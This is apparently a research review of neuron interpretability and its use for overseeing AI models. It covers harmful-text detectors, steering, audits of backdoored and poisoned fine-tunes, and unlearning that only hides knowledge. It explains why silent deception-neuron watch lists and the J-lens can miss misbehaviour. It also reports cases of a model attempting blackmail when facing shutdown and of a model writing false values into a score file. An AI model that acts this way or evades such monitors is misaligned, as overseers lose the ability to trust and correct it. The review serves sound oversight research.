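Bills and colleagues looked for units that were easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random combination of the neurons in a layer, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the combination to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. This comparison favours the combinations, because the procedure adjusted them to raise their scores but left the neurons unchanged. That weakens the support the result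 seemed to give to the view that concepts lie along combinations of neurons.

### People looking at image models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested people instead of GPT-4. Crowd workers saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The test covered 767 randomly chosen units in nine image models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. Most of the units were channels in convolutional networks, each of which applies one small filter across the whole image, rather than MLP neurons.

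People chose correctly about 80 percent of the time, with little difference between models. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no clear difference. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that larger models were easier to interpret, which they had thought possible because larger models have room to give more features their own units.

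The nine models differ in design as well as size, and the largest has only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. A flat average could also hide a split like the one Dravid and colleagues found between matched and unmatched neurons in vision models.

The 80 percent figure also makes the units look easier to understand than they are, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply even when the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. The units that people found easiest in the first test were not necessarily easy in the second.

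### Cammarata's case

Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, for his October 2026 essay. He blames its unreadable late layers on weak tools for inspecting neurons and on flaws in the architecture, which later designs fixed for other reasons.

Cammarata also withdraws an example that helped persuade researchers of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found that a car feature in InceptionV1 fed into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

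Superposition could still occur elsewhere, even without this example. Another candidate is the combination of three neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" in Pythia. They showed that a researcher can identify the phrase from these neurons, but not that the model uses the combination. Cammarata found the same gap in his own example.

His main evidence about size comes from InceptionV1 models spanning a 300-fold range of sizes. As the models grow, one general car neuron is replaced by several neurons for particular kinds of car. With this feature splitting, more neurons respond to cars, but each stays selective.

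For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so 65,000 to 130,000 poles would remain unexplained.

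He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and roughly similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-32B is dense, so the 90 percent figure can't come from a router sorting tokens before they reach the neurons, which is the explanation inneratom-ai suspects for some mixture-of-experts models.

If these estimates are right, the proportion of neurons with one main function hardly changes between 32 billion and a few trillion parameters. There is little evidence for models above 35 billion parameters, though, because the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues studies a model of that size.

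The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't establish a trend with model size either, because GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B also differ in design and training, and the researchers used different tools and standards for what counts as interpretable. Testing GPT-2 XL with the 2026 tools would show how much of the rise comes from the tools alone.

### How "iy" became "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from its original function to related ones, and from those to others. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", which contains them, and finally "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy".

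The finished neuron responds to a pair of letters and to a phrase without those letters, so someone who hadn't watched it develop might well call it polysemantic, though only two short steps connect the two. Under superposition, by contrast, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so there is no reason to expect their meanings to be related. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they too had spread into neighbouring concepts.

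A few short steps can connect almost any two ideas, so the test needs a baseline, which could come from showing a judge pairs of jobs taken from two different neurons and counting how often it finds a plausible link. How a neuron developed also doesn't change what happens when someone switches it off. Removing the "iy" neuron could affect "do it yourself" whether the two came together by accident or by gradual extension. The neuron is therefore easier to understand than it first appears, but no more selective.

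### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

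AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

| Task, given only the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Say whether the neuron will be active in a passage | 95% correct, against random text |
| Guess its activation token by token where it is strongly active | Recovers 73% of the damage from ablating it |
| Write text that activates it | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

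The first task is fairly easy because the comparison passages are random. A judge given the description "ships" could separate passages about the Titanic from random ones even if the neuron responds only to the Titanic. The comparison would need to include passages about other ships to show that the description is precise.

A judge that is 95 percent accurate can also raise many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge correctly classifies 95 percent of the passages where it is active and 95 percent of those where it is not. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages, but it would also flag 4,995 in which the neuron is inactive. The neuron would be active in fewer than 2 percent of the flagged passages.

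The second test is harder to pass, because the guesses have to reproduce the neuron's effect on the model. The 73 percent is a proportion of only the damage that could be restored. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that could be restored, the guesses would restore about 0.058. The result also covers only strong activations, whereas Bills and colleagues scored their explanations on both random passages and the strongest ones. Even so, it is much better evidence than a correlation would be that a description captures something the model uses. Earlier intervention tests, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found that even the most confident GPT-4 explanations had little or no causal effect.

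### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap also studied what a neuron contributes, not just the text that activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the context determines whether the neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream.

To read these pushes, they used the J-lens. Dravid and colleagues compared output vectors directly with the vocabulary, which ignores what later layers do to those vectors. The J-lens accounts for the later layers by using Jacobians, tables of how fast a model's later values change when the stream changes slightly. It averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

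With this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The neuron for both John the Ripper and the evangelist does not count as contributing unrelated concepts, because it adds "John" in each case. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

The 1 percent is a proportion of cases, not of neurons, so a neuron can still do different things at different times. For example, a neuron that adds "winter" when its activation is positive and "profit" when it is negative never adds two concepts at once. Cammarata's count of poles also treats such a neuron as two clean halves, but switching off the whole neuron still removes both functions.

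The readings contain some noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the J-lens average, and that an improved version more reliably shows the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. Noise could hide a second concept or make one appear that isn't there, so it's unclear whether it would raise or lower the 1 percent figure.

### What counts as one job?

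Cammarata acknowledges that his 90 percent depends on where he sets several thresholds, including how broadly he defines a job. A neuron that responds to closely related idioms in English and French could have one job or two. He thinks little depends on the answer and that the reason for sharing a neuron matters more. That may be true for someone trying to understand a network, but a percentage that depends on the definition is a poor basis for comparing models. A judge who uses broader categories for a large model's unfamiliar concepts would count a larger share of neurons as having one job in that model than in a small one.

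Another threshold is the weakest activation that counts. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons had no arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations, but these samples were small.

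A "strong" activation can mean one that is high relative to the neuron's maximum, or one that falls in a fixed top percentage of tokens. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 20 and it exceeds 10 on only 5 of 10,000 tokens. If we count only activations above half the maximum, we get those 5 tokens, which may all be about the Titanic. If we count the top 3 percent, we get 300 tokens, nearly all with much weaker activations, and the neuron may seem to respond to travel in general. Cammarata prefers to judge each neuron by its own range instead of standardising the cut-off.

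Tigges and colleagues have a good reason to concentrate on strong activations, because they found that a neuron has most of its influence in the top and bottom 3 percent of its activations. But Zimmermann and colleagues' participants struggled at the 99th percentile, which is well inside that range. The two results come from very different models. The AI agents could also run experiments on a neuron, while the crowd workers saw only 18 example images. It would be useful to know whether the Goodfire descriptions predict activations at the 98th percentile as well as they predict the highest ones.

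Imperfect tools can also make neurons look harder to describe than they are. Many of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". Cammarata's tool did not reveal the connection because it used only the preceding text.

No one has yet independently checked the 90 percent figure. On November 28, 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test it, but appears not to have released any results by early December.

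### Which texts did the researchers use?

Descriptions can only reflect the text on which researchers observed the neuron. Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. The "prime factors" neuron in Pythia shows how this can happen, because it looks like a German neuron if we read only its strongest activations.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this objection to Goodfire's results. Researchers want to interpret models partly in order to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so a description should work in unfamiliar situations as well as on ordinary text. The post asks what texts Goodfire used and suggests several harder kinds:

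- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- strings of random words, and rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in later training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

It also proposes judging an explanation of the model's behaviour by whether we learn more from it than from reading the prompt.

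Goodfire's third test partly addresses the objection. Text written from a description activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions apply to text outside that collection. But this shows only that the described concept activates the neuron. It can't reveal unrelated inputs that also activate it, which might include jailbreaks or odd strings of tokens. If larger models have more specialised neurons, a text collection of fixed size will contain fewer examples for each one, and the risk of missing a second function will grow.

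### Readable neurons can still be numerous

Even if every neuron had one clear function, a concept could involve any number of neurons. For example, 90 percent of neurons could be readable in both a small model with 100,000 neurons and a large one with 1,000,000, and the number involved in a given concept could still differ between the two.

| | Readable neurons | Concepts represented | Neurons per concept |
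|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 90,000 | 9,000 | 10 |
| Large model, if it learns more concepts | 900,000 | 90,000 | 10 |
| Large model, if it uses more neurons for each | 900,000 | 9,000 | 100 |

Auditing neurons one at a time would give the same result for all three rows. But the number of neurons per concept is the same in the first two rows and ten times higher in the third, so by that measure concepts are less localized there. To tell the two large models apart, a researcher would have to group the descriptions by concept and count the neurons in each group.

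A concept can also be localized in a neuron that isn't easy to describe. One neuron in Pythia-70M is enough to detect "prime factors", but it also activates on unrelated text, which makes it very hard to describe. Facts in current models are closer to the opposite case, since they involve many neurons, most of which represent something recognisable.

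## What do these trends mean for overseeing frontier models through their neurons?

A developer could use neurons to detect a concept while a model is running, steer the model's behaviour, audit what fine-tuning changed, or show that a dangerous ability or intention is absent. If larger models use more neurons for each concept, detection may get only slightly worse, but showing that an ability or intention is absent becomes much harder. In the second part of their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons for detection, steering and auditing in open-weight models.

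### Detecting harmful text

A detector needs at least one neuron that is reliably active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. It doesn't matter how many other neurons track the concept, or how much the model depends on the chosen one. Removing one French neuron barely affected Pythia-6.9B, but an observer can still use a neuron like that to recognize French passages. Detection also requires descriptions of neurons that are good enough for someone to find the right one.

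Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. Both methods used the passages that activate each neuron most, an automated description of the neuron, and the words it promotes according to the J-lens. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search did, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still.

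Neurons are therefore most useful when no labelled examples exist yet, such as when a new kind of misuse appears. Once examples exist, a trained classifier can learn how to weight many signals. A neuron-based detector can also draw on a larger group of neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), for example, applies its findings on safety neurons to detect unsafe replies before the model writes them.

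Harmful text is easier to detect through neurons than harmful intent. A neuron for explosives could be active on a bomb-maker's question, a news report and a chemistry lesson. Li and colleagues had to avoid a similar problem when they searched for refusal neurons. A probe trained to separate harmful requests from safe ones might have learned to recognise weapons, so they trained theirs on harmful requests that the model had refused and safe ones that it had answered. To detect deception, an overseer would need labels for deceptive behaviour, which are harder to get because a successful deception looks like an honest reply.

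Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task, is one such behaviour. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and trained probes to detect it in real time. Two months later, Goodfire published its case that individual neurons are readable. So even the company that argues most strongly for reading neurons has used trained probes for monitoring.

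### Steering with a neuron's output vector

To steer a model, researchers can add a neuron's output vector to the residual stream themselves, whether or not the neuron is active. With $h$ for the stream and $c$ for a strength they choose:

$$h' = h + c \, w_{\text{out}}$$

People who steer a model with a neuron set $c$ themselves, so the neuron's normal effect on the model doesn't limit them. They need to know what the neuron's output vector means, but it doesn't matter how many other neurons write the same thing. Shone and Dunlap found that steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

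Very strong pushes can give unreliable results. In the *Neuron Persona Library*, about a third of replies to strong pushes changed when only the batch, the set of prompts the computer processed together, was different. The clearest personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared when the researchers reran them in three batch layouts.

Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* describes steering models through small groups of neurons, which for some behaviours could be found with as few as eight pairs of contrasting prompts. Steering left scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, unchanged at every strength, but a model could keep its score and still start refusing harmless requests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites evidence of this trade-off from O'Brien and colleagues, who constantly amplified refusal through sparse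 autoencoder features. The survey recommends treating detection and control as separate claims, since a feature can work well for detection but poorly for control.

Suppressing a concept is more sensitive to the number of neurons. If 400 neurons contribute equally to a concept, switching off 40 of them leaves 90 percent of their combined contribution. If the neurons write in roughly the same direction, researchers can instead remove that direction from the residual stream, which also removes the contributions of neurons they haven't identified. But this doesn't work for neurons that write the concept in other directions, and it removes the concept even when the model is processing harmless text.

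### Auditing what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but normally not its architecture, so an auditor can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the base model. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known fault. Some had backdoors, so they misbehaved only when a prompt contained a secret trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. A third group came from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs don't mention it.

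Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour, then built auditing methods that try to find the behaviour from the weights. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which suggests that auditors can often still use a description written for a neuron in the base model after fine-tuning.

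This kind of audit requires readable neurons and a change concentrated in few enough of them to stand out, however many neurons the concept itself involves. If fine-tuning shifts a million neurons slightly, ranking them by how much they changed may reveal little, even if every one has a clear description. Whether fine-tuning changes a smaller share of neurons in larger models is unknown.

Other audits of fine-tuning don't rely on neurons. *Watch the Weights* subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, finds the directions of greatest change, and monitors how closely the model's activations line up with them. On backdoored models, this method stopped up to 100 percent of attacks, with false alarms on less than 1.2 percent of inputs.

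*CANARY* compares the two models' activations on unlabelled prompts, using a sparse autoencoder to filter out differences of style. In its tests, harmful behaviour didn't show up in generated text until more than 7.5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. With 1 percent poisoned, the method ranked every contaminated model above every clean one (a perfect AUROC).

No one appears to have tested these methods and neuron comparisons on the same models, so we can't say which works best. All of them need the base model, and none can reveal a problem that existed before fine-tuning.

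### Most unlearning seems to hide knowledge

Unlearning methods train a model to forget something, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. The usual test is whether the model now fails questions on the subject. It could fail because the knowledge is gone, or because something stops the model from using it.

Shone and Dunlap examined publicly released models that other researchers had trained to forget the material behind WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of a benchmark for hazardous knowledge. They used neurons to find out how each family of unlearning methods lowers accuracy and whether the facts remain in the model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge. Where the unlearning generalised, it seemed to work like a backdoor. A backdoored model changes its behaviour when a trigger appears in its input. The hazardous subject could similarly act as the trigger, making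 an unlearned model answer badly whenever the subject comes up.

The results in *Watch the Weights* also support this. Its method detected, with up to 95.42 percent accuracy, when a model was processing a topic that unlearning had supposedly erased, and could steer the model to recover the information.

The way models store facts may explain why training so often hides facts instead of removing them. A fact usually involves many neurons that also have other uses, so removing it would mean changing many neurons without damaging their other functions. Adding a switch that recognises the subject takes far fewer changes, and training that rewards wrong answers on one subject and normal performance elsewhere does not favour the harder solution. If larger models spread a fact over more neurons, training should be more likely to hide it, though nobody appears to have tested this.

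Hidden knowledge may be safe enough when the developer controls access to the model. It is a much bigger problem when the weights are public, because anyone who finds the mechanism that hides the knowledge can try to disable it.

### Why a silent watch list proves little

Suppose an overseer monitors all 40 neurons that track deception in a small model, and the model's larger successor has 400 such neurons. Monitoring only 40 in the successor would cover just a tenth of them. How much this matters depends on whether the 400 neurons respond to the same cases or to different ones.

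Let $p$ be the fraction of replies that are deceptive and $m$ the fraction of deceptive replies on which every listed neuron stays inactive. If the listed neurons never raise a false alarm, the probability that a reply is deceptive even though the list is silent is

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}$$

The table assumes that 1 percent of replies are deceptive. "Split" means each neuron responds to a separate, equal share of the deceptive replies. "Copies" means every neuron responds to deception in general, but each misses half of the deceptive replies at random.

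| Model | Neurons listed | Deceptive replies missed | Chance that a silent reply is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, split | 40 of 40 | None | 0% |
| Large, split | 40 of 400 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Large, split | 360 of 400 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Large, copies | 40 of 400 | Almost none | Almost 0% |

If the neurons are copies, the old list of neurons works as well as before. If they have split the concept between them, seeing that the listed neurons aren't firing lowers the estimated chance of deception only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, which is almost no reassurance. Cammarata saw splitting in image models, but an overseer of a language model would not know in advance which case applies.

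No study has directly measured how fast the list would have to grow, either. The closest figure is the twentyfold rise that inneratom-ai found in the number of neurons Gemma 3 models need per token, but this covers everything the model does on a token. If the neurons for deception multiplied at the same rate, a list of 40 would have to grow to 800.

Finding the rest is difficult because searches tend to miss neurons that duplicate ones already found, and two searches of the same model can return different lists. The backup neurons that Li and colleagues found are a particular problem for anyone who combines monitoring with steering, because suppressing the listed neurons could shift the behaviour to unlisted backups. Training a model to keep the listed neurons inactive could have the same effect.

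Showing that a concept is absent is therefore the most demanding of the four uses. Encoding the concept in few neurons helps only if the overseer knows there are few and has found them all.

### What descriptions of every neuron would solve

If every neuron in each new model had a description, an overseer could rebuild the list of neurons to watch for that model. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An 8-billion-parameter model writes these descriptions with little compute, and on automated measures they are about as good as a human expert's. An overseer could search such descriptions for "deception" and might find, say, 40 neurons in one model and 400 in the next.

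However, the number of errors would grow with the size of the catalogue. If a search wrongly matched one neuron in a thousand, it would add about 460 irrelevant neurons to the list for Llama 3.1 8B and about 2,300 for LLaMA-2 70B. Someone would have to check these neurons or accept the false alarms.

A more serious problem is that the right neurons may have the wrong descriptions. For example, Choi and colleagues' description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John. Tigges and colleagues also found weak activations harder to describe precisely than strong ones. Weak activations matter less to the model, but many of them together could still matter.

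Even an error-free catalogue of neurons would not show whether a model can deceive. A model can recall a fact through neurons that each represent only part of it. It might similarly produce a lie by combining neurons for the user's beliefs, the true answer and contradiction, all of which have honest uses. Then no neuron in the catalogue would be labelled "deception", and the overseer would have to understand how the neurons work together and account for the attention heads that move information between tokens.

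Testing every neuron directly is possible only on a small scale. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each neuron in Qwen3-8B up and down on a single prompt, which took 1,891,603 replies, including retries at lower strengths. It warns that a neuron may act differently on other prompts.

### Probes, autoencoders and lenses

Neurons had fallen out of favour as a monitoring tool by 2025. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) call splitting a network into neurons, attention heads or layers the naive approach, because single neurons respond to several kinds of feature. They also warn that probes detect correlations, so a probe for deception might respond to something that merely accompanies deception.

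Sparse autoencoders, which were supposed to provide cleaner units than neurons, lose information. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Neurons don't lose this information, and Arora and colleagues needed about as many neurons as autoencoder features to explain a behaviour, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders.

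Anthropic's main published alternative to counting neurons is the J-lens, which its researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Shone and Dunlap later applied it to neurons' output vectors, but it can also read the residual stream directly. There it scores every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are words that the model is disposed to produce now or later, even if it never does.

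The residual stream sums the outputs of all neurons, so if 400 neurons each add a little of "fraud", the lens can detect the total without anyone having to find the 400. An increase in the number of neurons per concept therefore affects this method much less than it affects a watch list of neurons.

The same researchers compared J-lens directions with the output vectors of single neurons in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplified J-lens directions about ten times as much as random directions, but it amplified single neurons' output vectors no more than random ones. This suggests that later layers respond more to a whole concept than to one neuron's contribution.

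In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 had to decide whether to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed such words from the stream, the rate at which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. So its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, though it still declined in most runs.

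The J-lens also has blind spots. It can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that what the lens reads makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed that part, the model still wrote fluently and pulled facts out of passages, but its multi-step reasoning nearly disappeared. They say that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might also bypass what the lens can read. One model that they knew to be misaligned on coding tasks showed no sign of it in the J-lens on other prompts. Finding nothing with the lens is therefore no better as proof of absence than finding nothing with a watch list. Neurons might help cover the automatic processing that the lens misses.

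In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) described activations in whole sentences. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a test where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those with the baseline tools. Full sentences can express relationships that a list of words can't, but the method takes more compute and can make up details that aren't in the activations.

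### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the evidence for neuron-based oversight comes from open models well below the frontier. Choi and colleagues' catalogue and Arora and colleagues' main circuits come from models with 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the Goodfire paper has 35 billion. Cammarata reports readable neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but he calls his essay a working hypothesis, and an overseer needs more than readable neurons. None of these studies measures how detection, steering or auditing changes across several sizes of one model family.

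Anthropic has published more about the internals of its large models, but mainly about the residual stream. The J-lens study covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used the lens and natural language autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 before release. In one test from that audit, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system it was supposed to improve, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

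The J-lens study also compared models of different sizes, which is rare. When Claude models were told to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. This makes larger models easier to read in one respect, but also suggests they have more control over what the lens shows. Their control was incomplete, since concepts they were told to ignore still appeared more often than concepts that were never mentioned.

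No laboratory appears to have published the number of neurons per concept, or a description of every neuron, for its own frontier model. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL rather than those of GPT-4. Outside researchers can't study the neurons of closed models, because they would need the weights or internal activations, which the developers don't release.
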